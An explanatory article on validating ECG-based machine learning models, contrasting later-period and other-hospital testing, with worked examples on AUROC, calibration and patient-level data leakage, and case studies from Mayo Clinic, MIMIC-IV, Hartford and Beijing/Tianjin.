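# Testing ECG prediction models in later periods and at other hospitals

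## How ECG models are built and tested

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, made through electrodes on the skin. It takes about ten seconds and costs little, so hospitals record many of them. Doctors use ECGs to look for abnormal rhythms, heart attacks and problems in how electrical signals travel through the heart. Over the past decade, researchers have also trained computer models to detect what doctors can't see in the recording, such as signs of a weak heart muscle or of an illness that has not started yet. These models take in the recording, sometimes with the patient's age and sex, and return the probability that the patient has or will develop a given condition.

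Many ECG models are built from the records of one hospital or hospital group over a particular period. Further testing is needed to show whether their predicted probabilities are still accurate for that hospital's patients a few years later, or for patients in another city. Temporal validation tests the model on patients the developing hospital saw after the training period. Independent-site validation tests it on patients from a hospital or study that supplied no data for building the model. Papers often blur the two, although they measure different things.

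### From heartbeat to numbers

Each heartbeat starts with an electrical impulse in the sinoatrial node, a patch of tissue in the heart's right upper chamber. The impulse spreads from the upper chambers to the lower ones. On the ECG, activation of the upper chambers makes a small bump, the P wave. Activation of the lower chambers makes a tall spike, the QRS complex, and their recovery makes the T wave.

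A standard ECG has 12 leads. A lead here means a voltage difference between points on the body, which gives one view of the heart, rather than a wire. Six limb leads show the heart in the vertical plane, and six chest leads (V1 to V6) show it in the horizontal plane. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* (Chen, Huang and Hou, 2026) stresses that the leads are projections of one electrical source, not 12 independent signals. Any two limb leads are enough to calculate the other four, so two limb leads and the six chest leads contain all the information, and some models use only eight leads.

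The machine measures the voltage in each lead, commonly 500 times a second, and filters out interference before storing the result. At that rate, a ten-second ECG has 5,000 numbers per lead and 60,000 across all 12 leads, arranged in a grid with one row per lead and one column per moment. Other systems measure 250 or 400 times a second, so developers have to resample every recording to a common rate. Otherwise, the same heartbeat would look stretched or squeezed depending on where the ECG came from.

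### Training against a reference standard

The network also needs the right answer for each training patient, which comes from a measurement called the reference standard. For a weak heart muscle, this is usually an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. It gives the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves it at each beat. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) traces the field back to a 2019 study in which Attia and colleagues paired ECGs with echocardiograms and trained a network to identify patients with an ejection fraction of 35% or lower. They used data from more than 44,000 patients to develop the network and from over 52,000 to test it.

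The usual design is a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along the signal and combines their outputs, layer by layer, into one number *p* between 0 and 1. The filters start out random. For each training ECG the software compares *p* with the label *y* (1 for a patient with the condition, 0 for one without) by means of a penalty:

$$L = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

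For a patient who has the condition, the penalty is about 0.11 for an output of 0.9 and about 2.30 for an output of 0.1. The software adjusts every weight slightly to lower the average penalty, and goes through the training set many times. Developers use a separate group of patients to decide when to stop training and to set the threshold, the output at or above which a patient counts as positive. Once they have fixed the weights, the input processing and the threshold, the model is locked.

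The network can learn from more than signs of weak heart muscle, because any pattern that correlates with the label lowers the penalty. Chen and colleagues warn that these patterns include traces of the recording device, the filtering and the institution's habits. The label can also be worse than it looks. *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2020), a benchmark study on the large public ECG collection PTB-XL, acknowledges that cardiologists wrote the collection's labels from the ECG alone. A model trained on those labels can learn to agree with cardiologists, but an echocardiogram is separate evidence about the heart.

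Low ejection fraction is a present condition, so the model estimates what a scan done around the time of the ECG would find. In forecasting, the label depends on what happens to the patient over the months or years after the ECG. A forecast therefore needs a time horizon and enough follow-up to see who falls ill. A five-year forecast for patients seen in 2021 can't be scored until 2026. Treatment in between can also distort the score, because if doctors act on a warning and prevent the event, the warning looks wrong. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) singles out this problem as particularly awkward.

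Detecting a current condition and forecasting a future one can overlap. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, can come and go, and a ten-second ECG can easily miss it. A model that seems to forecast it from a normal-looking ECG may partly be detecting patients who already have it. Shaulian and colleagues also report that patients whom the 2019 model flagged despite a preserved ejection fraction were more likely to develop a weak ventricle later. Those patients count as false positives if the model is scored on detection, but some of them count as correct predictions if it is scored on forecasting.

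### The measures, on 1,000 invented patients

Suppose a hospital runs a locked model on 1,000 patients and also gives them all echocardiograms. The echocardiograms show low ejection fraction in 100 patients, so the prevalence is 10%. The model's threshold is 0.20.

| | Low ejection fraction | No low ejection fraction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 0.20 or more (positive) | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Output below 0.20 (negative) | 20 | 810 | 830 |
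| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who test positive, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without it who test negative, 810 of 900, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of positive patients who really have the condition: 80 of 170, or 47%. It depends on prevalence, and the link is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence} + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{prevalence})}$$

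Now take the same model to a clinic where only 2% of patients have a low ejection fraction, and leave sensitivity and specificity as they were. Among 1,000 patients there are 16 true positives and 98 false ones, and the positive predictive value is 14%. The model has not changed at all. (In real hospitals sensitivity and specificity can shift as well, because the patients differ in more than how many of them are ill.)

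The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) needs no threshold. Pairing each of the 100 patients who have the condition with each of the 900 who do not gives 90,000 pairs. If the patient with the condition gets the higher output in 81,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Clinical papers often call the AUROC the c-statistic, and call what it measures discrimination.

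Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Suppose 100 of the 170 positive patients have outputs close to 0.30. If about 30 of them have a low ejection fraction, the model is well calibrated in that range. If only 15 do, its outputs there are twice as high as they should be.

The AUROC cannot detect this kind of error. Halving every output in the example keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.90. But the 100 patients with outputs near 0.30 now have outputs near 0.15 and test negative. If the other 70 patients who tested positive all had outputs above 0.40 originally, and 50 of them have the condition, sensitivity at the locked threshold falls from 80% to 50%.

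Something similar happened to EuroSCORE, a formula from the 1990s that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted an average death rate of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Using the formula in another country had a similar effect. Altman, Vergouwe and colleagues (2009) report in *Prognosis and prognostic research* that among Australian patients in three risk groups, only half as many died as EuroSCORE predicted, though it still ranked patients well. Recalibration, which adjusts the outputs to local data, can often correct such a gap once it has been measured.

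### The internal test, and how one patient can spoil it

Testing a model on the patients it was trained on overstates its performance. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* by repeatedly fitting the same simple model to samples of different sizes from a trauma trial. In small samples, the AUROC on the training patients ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 in large samples.

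The common remedy is an internal test, in which researchers split the patients at random, train the model on one part and test it on the rest. Collins and colleagues object that this wastes data and tempts researchers to repeat the split until they get a number they like. They prefer methods that use the whole dataset, such as refitting the model on many random resamples. They accept that a split may be unavoidable for deep networks, which are too slow to train hundreds of times, provided both parts are very large. ECG networks generally fall under this exception.

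Test results can depend on whether the data are split by patient or by recording, because hospital patients often have several ECGs over the years. Suppose a man with a low ejection fraction has ten, and a random split by recording puts eight in the training set and two in the test set. His QRS complex has a distinctive shape that barely changes from year to year. The network can link that shape to the label "low" during training and get his two test ECGs right without having learned anything that would help with other patients.

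How much this inflates the result depends on how many test patients also have ECGs in the training set. In the earlier example, 100 test patients have low ejection fraction and the network's true sensitivity is 80%. If 30 of them also have ECGs in the training set, and the network gets all 30 right because their test ECGs resemble their training ECGs, it finds those 30 plus 80% of the other 70, for a measured sensitivity of 86%. If only 3 patients overlap, the measured sensitivity is 80.6%, a difference too small to notice.

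That individual ECGs are recognisable enough for this is well established. *Not quite unreasonable effectiveness of machine learning algorithms* (2018) describes a network that was able to tell, with 95% accuracy, which of 23 patients a 16-second stretch of ECG came from. The size of the resulting error varies enormously:

- *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) compares two splits of a standard arrhythmia database for the same network. With separate patients in training and test, the network found 9.7% of the abnormal beats that arise above the ventricles. With single beats dealt out at random, so that neighbouring beats from one person landed on both sides, it found 90.0%.
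- In *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, the correlation between estimated and measured blood pressure was between 0.29 and 0.37 with a split by person. With a split by recording it rose to 0.59 for systolic and 0.63 for diastolic pressure.
- On PTB-XL the effect nearly vanishes. *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* gives an AUROC of 0.934 for a split by patient and 0.937 for a split by ECG, well inside the margin of error.

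In the PTB-XL study's table, the second measure, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.825 to 0.819, although the text reports a rise on both measures and calls the result a strong indication of leakage. The study goes on to give a better interpretation, that the harm from leakage grows with the share of test patients who also have recordings in the training set. PTB-XL has few repeat recordings per patient.

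Keeping a patient's ECGs from appearing in both the training and validation sets is mostly a matter of tracking which recordings belong to whom. In *CODE-II*, a collection of 2,735,269 ECG exams, each patient was assigned to training or validation before individual exams were considered, so all of a person's recordings stayed in the same set. A separate check for leaks followed. Shaulian and colleagues complain that many papers still do not state whether they split their data by patient or by exam.

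Even a clean split by patient draws both halves from the same hospital, machines and years. Van Calster and colleagues cite a network for spotting hip fractures on X-rays that reached an AUROC of 0.78 on randomly held-out images. When researchers compared fractured and unfractured hips in patients matched on traits such as age, sex and weight, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on factors such as scanner model and the priority of the X-ray order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. A random split could not have exposed the network's reliance on such factors, because both halves reflected the same scanners and ordering habits.

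### Later patients, or another hospital's patients

Temporal validation tests a model on ECGs from a later period, and independent-site validation tests it on ECGs from another hospital. Each removes some of the similarity between the development and test data. The model must stay unchanged in both. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) states that testing an existing model means applying it as originally specified, without refitting it to the new data.

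Testing a model in a later period changes different things from testing it at another hospital. *Temporal External Validation of a Customized Fetal Body Mass Index Percentile Model*, which tested a growth model for newborns at one hospital, notes that the earlier and later patients still had protocols, equipment, clinical practices and the population the hospital serves in common. All of these can differ at another hospital. The table shows the usual pattern for ECG models, though every row has exceptions.

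| | Temporal validation | Independent-site validation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Same catchment area; the mix drifts slowly, and some patients are returning ones | Different people, often with a different mix of ages, ethnic groups and illnesses |
| Referral habits | Mostly the same, unless a guideline or clinic changes | Different doctors decide who gets an ECG and who gets a scan |
| ECG machines | Mostly the same, with some replacements | Often another maker or model |
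| Software | The same until an upgrade | Often different filters and file formats |
| Reference standard | Usually the same laboratory and protocol | Different staff and equipment, sometimes a different definition |
| Treatment | New drugs and procedures arrive; local habits persist | Local habits differ, and so may access to care |
| Calendar time | Later, by design | Later, the same or even earlier |

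A temporal test checks whether a model still works at the hospital that developed it, while an independent-site test checks whether it works at another hospital. In *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* (2023), de Hond, Shah and colleagues match each test to the people who need its results. Clinicians and managers at the developing hospital need the temporal test before they rely on the model. Clinicians at a new hospital need evidence from their own site, and manufacturers, insurers and regulators want it from many sites.

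An independent-site test on ECGs from the same years as the training data (last row of the table) does not show how the model's performance changes over time. A model could perform well at three other hospitals and still become less accurate in later years at the hospital where it was developed.

The designs also differ in how easily developers can explain a bad result. In a temporal test, relatively little has changed, so the cause of a drop in performance, such as a new machine or a new kind of patient, may be fairly easy to find. At another hospital, nearly every factor changes at once, and a lower AUROC alone doesn't show which one is responsible. A good result is also somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the effects of two changes can cancel out.

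Temporal tests can leak data because patients return to the hospital, and someone whose 2018 ECG was used in training may well appear again in a 2021 test set. Shaulian and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that a split by date separates patients unless the paper says so. Whether to exclude returning patients is debatable, because the hospital will keep seeing them and using the model on them. But a result that combines them with new patients does not show how well the model performs on either group.

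### The dispute over "external"

Researchers agree on what these two designs are but use different names for them. Altman and colleagues describe three increasingly strict kinds of test: internal, temporal and external. They accept that a temporal test is independent of the original data and the development process, and call it "external in time". But they place it between internal and external tests because the patients and the clinical and laboratory techniques remain much alike. In their scheme, only data from a different centre can show whether a model generalises.

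Many later authors count temporal validation as external. Van Calster and colleagues define external validation to include testing on new patients from the same location at another time. De Hond and colleagues do too, and they add a third type, domain validation, for a different clinical setting, such as children instead of adults. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* uses the term "temporal external validation".

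Collins and colleagues instead distinguish internal from external validation by when the data are divided. If developers hold back the last few years of their own dataset while building the model, that is internal validation. If someone runs the finished model on data that the same hospital collected afterwards, that can be external. They advise against the first kind altogether, because training on the older years gives a model of outdated care, and training on the newer years leaves only historical patients to test it on. The first objection is a real drawback for ECG models, but the second has little force, since hardly anyone would train on the newer years and test on the older.

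In practice, researchers label later-period tests inconsistently. The newborn study has "temporal external validation" in its title, but Chen and colleagues, in their review, describe a test with the same design, of a Mayo Clinic model for cardiac amyloidosis (a disease in which protein deposits stiffen the heart), as "internal temporal validation only".

Sources disagree much less about how strong the evidence from temporal validation is. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, ranks it as a weak form of validation. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, an appraisal of 80 studies of AI against drug-resistant infections, follows the current reporting guideline, TRIPOD+AI, in counting it as external validation, but still calls it the weaker kind. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether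 "external" means outside the training data or outside the institution.

The dispute over what counts as "external validation" still matters because some journals require it before they will publish a new model, and readers tend to assume it means testing at another hospital. The same appraisal found seven studies that used "external" or "independent" to describe a random split of a single dataset, which no side of the dispute would accept. Readers learn very little from the phrase unless the paper also gives the hospital the test patients came from and the years their data cover.

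### Prospective is not the same as external

The term "prospective" is also confusing. In a retrospective test, researchers run the model on ECGs and outcomes already on file. In a prospective test, they set the plan before enrolling patients. Either kind of test can take place at any hospital. Altman and colleagues use the word more loosely when they call temporal validation a prospective evaluation. They mean that the patients date from after the model was developed, though the researchers may still be working from stored records.

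*Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* describes a recent model for intensive care that was tested separately on later patients and at another hospital. The developers built it on data from Seoul National University Hospital up to the end of 2019, then left its weights and preprocessing unchanged. They tested it first on later patients at the same hospital, then in the most formal of the three tests, a clinical trial there with endpoints fixed in advance, and finally at an independent hospital, Pusan National University Yangsan Hospital. They chose not to pool the three results or compare their AUROCs because the designs differ.

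A study that includes many hospitals may still test its model only internally. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of models for gallbladder surgery, found studies that pooled patients from several centres and then split the pool at random, so every centre in the test set had also supplied training patients. The review classed these tests as internal.

A prospective test also exposes the model to the hospital's daily routine. One common form is the silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients' data but nobody treating them sees its output. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends this step between testing on stored data and use at the bedside, since it checks the incoming data and the workflow as well as the predictions. A silent trial at the developing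 hospital may reveal, for example, that one ward's ECGs reach the server a day late, but it cannot show how well the model would perform on another hospital's machines.

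## Models followed over time at the hospital that built them

In 2019 the Mayo Clinic finished a model that detects cardiac amyloidosis from an ECG. The disease has two main forms. In the light-chain form, abnormal bone marrow cells produce the protein that builds up in the heart, and in the transthyretin form, the protein comes mostly from the liver. The model's AUROC in its original internal test was 0.91. In *Postdevelopment Performance and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram*, Harmon, Mangold and colleagues (2023) tested it, without changing the model or its threshold, on patients who came to Mayo with a new diagnosis between June 2019 and January 2022.

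They began with 676 patients and kept the 440 who had signs of the disease in the heart and a usable ECG within 180 days of diagnosis. For each patient, they chose 15 controls of the same age and sex (6,600 in all) whose echocardiograms showed a normal ejection fraction and no amyloidosis. They also excluded everyone whose ECGs had been used to build the model, because including them could have inflated the result.

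The AUROC was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.86), with a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 90%. Harmon and colleagues also calculated the AUROC for each month, leaving out three months with hardly any cases. It never fell below 0.70, and the yearly average stayed between 0.82 and 0.86 with no trend. Only May 2020, during the first surge of COVID-19 in the United States, stood out slightly.

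The AUROC dropped between the internal test and the follow-up, then stayed level for two and a half years. If the model had been slowly going out of date, its AUROC would have kept falling. The cause of the drop was probably present from the start of the follow-up, which suggests a difference between the two groups of test patients.

One possible explanation is the change in the mix of the two forms. Transthyretin amyloidosis made up 21% of the original cases but half of the later ones (221 of 440 in the paper's table, although its discussion gives 55.7%), because doctors had begun diagnosing it with a nuclear scan instead of a biopsy. A model trained mostly on the light-chain form might do worse on the other. The subgroup results are only weak evidence for this, although Harmon and colleagues think they support it. The AUROC was 0.85 for the light-chain form and 0.84 for the common, non-hereditary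 transthyretin form. Reweighting the later results to the original mix gives about 0.85, well short of 0.91.

They also suspected that people who had echocardiograms during the pandemic were unusually ill, which would produce more false positives among the controls. When they switched to controls who had never had an echocardiogram, the AUROC was 0.85, so this explanation looks unlikely too. A third possibility, which they could not test, is that some controls had undiagnosed amyloidosis or that some cases had no amyloidosis in the heart.

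The researchers checked whether more of the ECGs in May 2020 came from patients staying in the hospital, an effect they had seen in a later-period test of Mayo's low ejection fraction model. The proportion was about the same as in other months. Chance alone may explain the May result. The 440 cases over 32 months average about 14 a month. If the true AUROC is 0.84, a standard error formula gives a 95% range of about 0.71 to 0.97 for a month with that many cases, and one or two of the 29 monthly results should fall outside it by chance. With so few cases, a real but moderate drop lasting a month could also easily have gone unnoticed.

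### CaMPNet and the shifted dates

*Multimodal Transformer–Based Electrocardiogram Analysis for Cardiovascular Comorbidity Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop. Its network, CaMPNet, combines the ECG with the patient's age and sex and nine measurements made by the ECG machine. It returns a probability for each of 12 heart and lung conditions and for "normal". Diagnosis codes from the hospital record were the reference standard. The team used 384,877 ECGs from MIMIC-IV-ECG, a public collection from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They set aside the "most recent 10%" and divided the rest at random into training, validation and internal test sets. The mean AUROC was 0.845 on the internal test set and 0.715 on the most recent 10%.

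| Label | Share of internal test ECGs | AUROC, internal test | AUROC, "most recent 10%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 39.5% | 0.963 | 0.969 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 32.0% | 0.907 | 0.862 |
| Heart failure | 31.6% | 0.887 | 0.845 |
| Heart attack | 11.9% | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Atrioventricular block | 4.6% | 0.888 | 0.772 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 2.2% | 0.794 | 0.654 |
| Pulmonary hypertension | 7.5% | 0.796 | 0.641 |
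| Unstable angina | 3.5% | 0.820 | 0.658 |
| Aortic valve disease | 5.3% | 0.832 | 0.670 |
| Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 5.6% | 0.849 | 0.682 |
| Fast rhythms (supraventricular or ventricular) | 6.4% | 0.805 | 0.625 |
| Mitral valve disease | 4.8% | 0.771 | 0.578 |
| Cardiac arrest | 1.9% | 0.797 | 0.569 |

Scores for the three most common labels stayed about the same, but most of the rarer ones fell by 0.14 or more. Sensitivity for cardiac arrest fell from 28.5% to 3.9%, meaning the model identified about 27 of 700 cardiac arrest ECGs. Accuracy for that label was still 97%, because a model that never predicts cardiac arrest is right about 98% of the time.

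Yang and colleagues blame changes over time in equipment, recording and labelling. That explanation only works if the most recent 10% came from a later period, and it probably didn't. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) describe how dates are shifted to protect privacy in *MIMIC-IV*, the hospital database to which the ECGs belong. Each patient's dates are moved by a different random amount, to somewhere between 2100 and 2200. The gaps between one patient's visits stay correct, but two patients admitted in "2130" may have come to the hospital years apart. In *MIMIC-IV-ECG*, Gow, Pollard and colleagues (2023) describe the same kind of shift for the ECGs, which all date from 2008 to 2019.

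For example, a woman's ECG from 2009 with a shift of 180 years is dated 2189, and a man's ECG from 2018 with a shift of 95 years is dated 2113. Sorting by date puts her 2009 recording in the "most recent" test set and his 2018 recording in the training data. Across the whole collection, the sort mostly orders patients by their random shifts, so the last 10% is roughly a random sample of patients from all twelve years. Yang and colleagues call their split chronological and mention neither the shifted dates nor any correction for them, though they may have made a correction without reporting it.

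If they did sort by the shifted dates, something other than time has to explain the drop, and the most likely explanation is the random split of the remaining ECGs. The paper does not mention keeping each patient's ECGs together in that split. According to ECGBench, a benchmarking project, 92.8% of the ECGs in the collection come from patients with more than one, and a single patient contributed 260. If patients' ECGs were not kept together, many patients in the internal test would also have had ECGs in the training set. The 10% set would have had little of this overlap. The shifted dates span a century, but no patient's ECGs span more than twelve years of it, so a cut at one date leaves most patients entirely on one side.

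On this reading, the internal AUROC of 0.845 was too high from the start, and 0.715 is closer to what CaMPNet achieves on new patients from the same years. The pattern across diagnoses fits this explanation. A normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation is visible in the recording, but a code for cardiac arrest or mitral valve disease applies to a whole hospital stay, so a network that recognises the patient can get the label right without finding the disease. The size of the drop is also plausible. *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* found that leakage hardly affected performance over the whole test set but clearly raised it among patients who had most of their ECGs in the training data. Repeating CaMPNet's internal test with a split by patient would show whether this reading is correct.

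MIMIC-IV allows a real later-period test, though a coarse one, because it links one shifted year for each patient to an actual three-year range. In the MIMIC documentation's example, a patient's shifted year 2153 corresponds to 2008–2010, so an admission in 2154 took place in 2009–2011. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), a study of deaths in intensive care, used these ranges properly. It included one stay per patient, trained on the groups from 2008 to 2016, and tested separately on 2017–2019 and 2020–2022. Some other databases shift dates much less. Koscova (2025) describes an ECG collection whose dates move by at most 90 days, which keeps the year roughly right.

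### Ejection fraction in Connecticut, 2024–2025

Ning, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal and Explainable Machine Learning Approach to Diagnosing Multi-Class Ejection Fraction*, had the true dates of their ECGs because they worked with records from Hartford HealthCare, a hospital network in Connecticut. Their model sorts outpatients into four classes of ejection fraction. They calculated several hundred features from each ECG, added diagnoses, medications and body measurements from the health record, and trained a set of decision trees on this combined data rather than feeding the raw signal to a neural network. They developed the model on 36,784 ECGs from March 2020 to November 2023 and tested it on 19,966 ECGs from January 2024 to July 2025.

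| Ejection fraction | AUROC, internal | AUROC, later | Sensitivity, internal | Sensitivity, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% (severe) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 73% | 58% |
| 30–40% (moderate) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 57% | 60% |
| 40–50% (mild) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 63% | 56% |
| 50% or more (normal) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 99% | 98% |

Ning and colleagues conclude that discrimination remained stable, and the AUROCs support this. But sensitivity fell by 15 percentage points for the sickest patients, those with a severely reduced ejection fraction. The model identified about 243 of the roughly 420 later ECGs from these patients, whereas it would have identified about 306 at the internal test's sensitivity. The AUROC can remain stable despite such a loss because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no clinic would use.

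The size of that fall is uncertain because the internal test contained only about 83 severe cases, which makes the 73% imprecise. The paper is also unclear about whether the researchers kept the threshold fixed. If they chose a new one on the later data, the model was not fully locked. But specificity was 95% both times, so a different threshold can't account for much of the difference.

Ning and colleagues kept each patient's ECGs together when they divided the development data, but they do not say whether they excluded patients in the development data from the later group. Some patients probably appear in both groups, because the later group came from the same network only weeks after the development period ended. This is especially likely for people with weak hearts, who need repeated echocardiograms. An earlier diagnosis of cardiomyopathy (heart muscle disease) was one of the model's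 most influential inputs, so returning patients with a known diagnosis are easy to classify.

Overlap between training and test data can also come from pretraining. Some recent networks first learn general features from a very large set of ECGs, then learn the diagnosis from a smaller labeled set. *PACE-ECG* (2026) reports a split by patient for the second stage, but states that all of its internal test patients were in the pretraining data. The same overlap could occur in a later-period test if the pretraining archive ran past the cut-off date.

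### What changes inside one hospital

The Hartford study also tested versions of the model that used only one kind of input. The AUROC fell by 0.02 or 0.03 in each class with ECG features alone, and by as much as 0.07 with the health record alone (from 0.86 to 0.79 for moderate reduction). Records depend on what doctors prescribe and write down, which changes faster than the heart's electrical activity. *Predicting hypertension control using machine learning* gives examples from another set of records, where doctors prescribed one combination of blood pressure drugs more often over time and another less often, and average results on two routine blood tests rose.

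In October 2015, US hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which increased the number of diagnosis codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to predict death in hospital for each year of MIMIC-IV from 2008 to 2019, then tested every model on every year. The models did best on years that used the same edition of the codes as their training data. The share of patients who died hardly changed, so it does not explain this pattern. The researchers had to estimate the true years from MIMIC's three-year ranges, and could be off by one. A coding change can also hurt an ECG model that takes no codes as input if codes serve as its reference standard, because patients with the same heart condition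 may then be labeled differently.

Changes in referral and diagnosis can alter who ends up in the test group, as the nuclear scan did for amyloidosis at Mayo. An epidemic can alter the group within weeks. April 2020 was one of the months that Harmon and colleagues had to leave out, because so few new amyloidosis patients had a usable ECG. Replacing ECG machines or upgrading their filters may also slightly change the signal the model receives. The Boston hospital's ECGs come from machines by at least three makers.

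A test on stored files can miss problems that arise in live use. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that when a hospital starts running a model on current patients, the links between its record system and the model's inputs may change, and some data may arrive later than in the research files.

### Why one pooled result can hide a failure

Many of these changes are sudden, and some are brief. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 440 patients with a disease, spread evenly over 32 months, and its sensitivity is normally 65%. A software fault then cuts sensitivity to 20% for two months, so the model misses four out of five of the roughly 28 patients tested in that time. Sensitivity over all 32 months is still 62%, and the drop from 65% is within the margin of error for a test of that size.

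Monthly results make a large failure of this kind easier to spot and to date. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* followed a model for heart failure and stroke risk that was trained only on patients up to the end of 2013. Its monthly AUROC declined slowly at first, then fell quickly between October and December 2015, when the codes changed. A single figure for all the later years would have combined the slow and sudden declines and given no hint of the cause. Monthly results are less precise, though, because each month may include few cases (about 14 in the Mayo follow-up). For a rare disease, it may be more useful to report quarterly results or check the inputs (how many ECGs arrive, from which machines, and with what range of voltages).

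### What stays the same

A test at one hospital can only show how a model handles changes that occur there. Suppose that most of a hospital's amyloidosis patients have their ECGs in one specialist clinic, and that the clinic's machines leave a faint artifact in the signal. A network could learn to treat the artifact as a sign of the disease, much as the hip fracture network described earlier relied on the scanner. Its AUROC would stay high for as long as the clinic kept its machines, but would drop at a hospital that arranged its clinics differently. Nothing suggests that the Mayo model works this way, but two and a half years of steady results at Mayo can't rule it out.

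The patients may also vary little. About nine in ten in the Mayo follow-up were white. Among Hispanic patients the AUROC was 0.66, but only eight of them had amyloidosis, and the confidence interval runs from 0.42 (worse than guessing) to 0.90. Testing the model at a hospital that treats many Hispanic patients could narrow that interval much sooner than more years of follow-up at the same hospital, which would add Hispanic patients with amyloidosis only slowly.

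Calibration can also drift while the AUROC stays stable, as it did for EuroSCORE. Ning and colleagues warn against treating their model's outputs as calibrated probabilities and expect each new site to need its own thresholds and recalibration.

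## One model tested both in a later period and in another city

Every result in the previous section came from the hospital that built the model. Comparing the effects of a later period and a new hospital requires testing the same model in both. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* with AnyECG-Echo, a model for detecting 13 structural heart problems, such as leaking valves and enlarged chambers. They built it at Peking University People's Hospital in Beijing, then tested it on patients from the development years, later patients at the same hospital, and patients at a hospital in Tianjin, about 140 km away.

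### Building AnyECG-Echo

The model uses only lead I, the voltage between the two arms, because wearable devices can record it. The recordings came from hospital ECGs, so they lack the movement artifacts of watch recordings. The software filters each ten-second recording and rescales it to the same average and spread. The rescaling removes differences in overall voltage between machines, along with any medical information in that voltage.

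The labels came from doctors' written echocardiogram reports. Reduced left ventricular function nominally means an ejection fraction below 53%, and a pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) means a gap of more than 10 mm. But a set of rules assigned the labels by searching the reports for terms, so they mostly reflect the doctor's wording rather than the measurements. He and colleagues paired each report with the closest ECG, at most ten days away.

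He and colleagues first trained the network to match ECGs with reports, by making its numerical summary of each ECG more similar to that of the patient's own report and less similar to those of other patients' reports. They then froze this part and trained a simple final layer to output 13 probabilities.

The Beijing data run from June 2015 to May 2023 and are split at November 2019. Of the 16,245 patients before the split, 10,067 were used for training, 2,100 for validation during development and 4,078 for the internal test. The later test had 4,523 patients and the Tianjin test 16,621. No patient appears in more than one group. He and colleagues call the later group a hold-out rather than a fully independent temporal validation, because the hospital, machines and doctors were the same. Most temporal validations also keep these the same, and doing so makes the contrast with Tianjin more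 useful.

### A small loss over time, a larger one in Tianjin

The table gives the AUROC for seven of the conditions, with the number of patients who had the condition in brackets.

| Condition | Internal test | Later patients, Beijing | Tianjin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced left ventricular function | 0.924 (110) | 0.920 (139) | 0.866 (1,478) |
| Left atrial enlargement | 0.665 (1,289) | 0.657 (1,406) | 0.610 (10,087) |
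| Widened ascending aorta | 0.685 (342) | 0.677 (507) | 0.635 (1,808) |
| Left ventricular enlargement | 0.868 (197) | 0.838 (216) | 0.698 (26) |
| Aortic regurgitation (leaking valve) | 0.928 (17) | 0.807 (27) | 0.639 (265) |
| Pericardial effusion | 0.728 (88) | 0.691 (96) | 0.832 (67) |
| Mitral stenosis (narrowed valve) | 0.836 (8) | 0.889 (11) | 0.906 (22) |
| Unweighted mean of all 13 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

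The mean fell by about 0.03 over time and 0.07 in Tianjin, but it is unweighted, so a condition with eight cases affects it as much as one with 1,289. Nearly all of the drop over time comes from aortic regurgitation, aortic stenosis and right ventricular enlargement, none of which had more than 42 cases in either Beijing test. The average for the other ten conditions fell by less than 0.002.

The first three rows of the table are more reliable because they're the only conditions with over 100 cases in every test. Their AUROCs fell by less than 0.01 in the later period and by 0.05 to 0.06 in Tianjin. For all three, the confidence interval in Tianjin lies entirely below the one for later patients in Beijing. So this model's AUROC fell several times as much in another city as in a later period, at least for the conditions with enough cases to measure it well.

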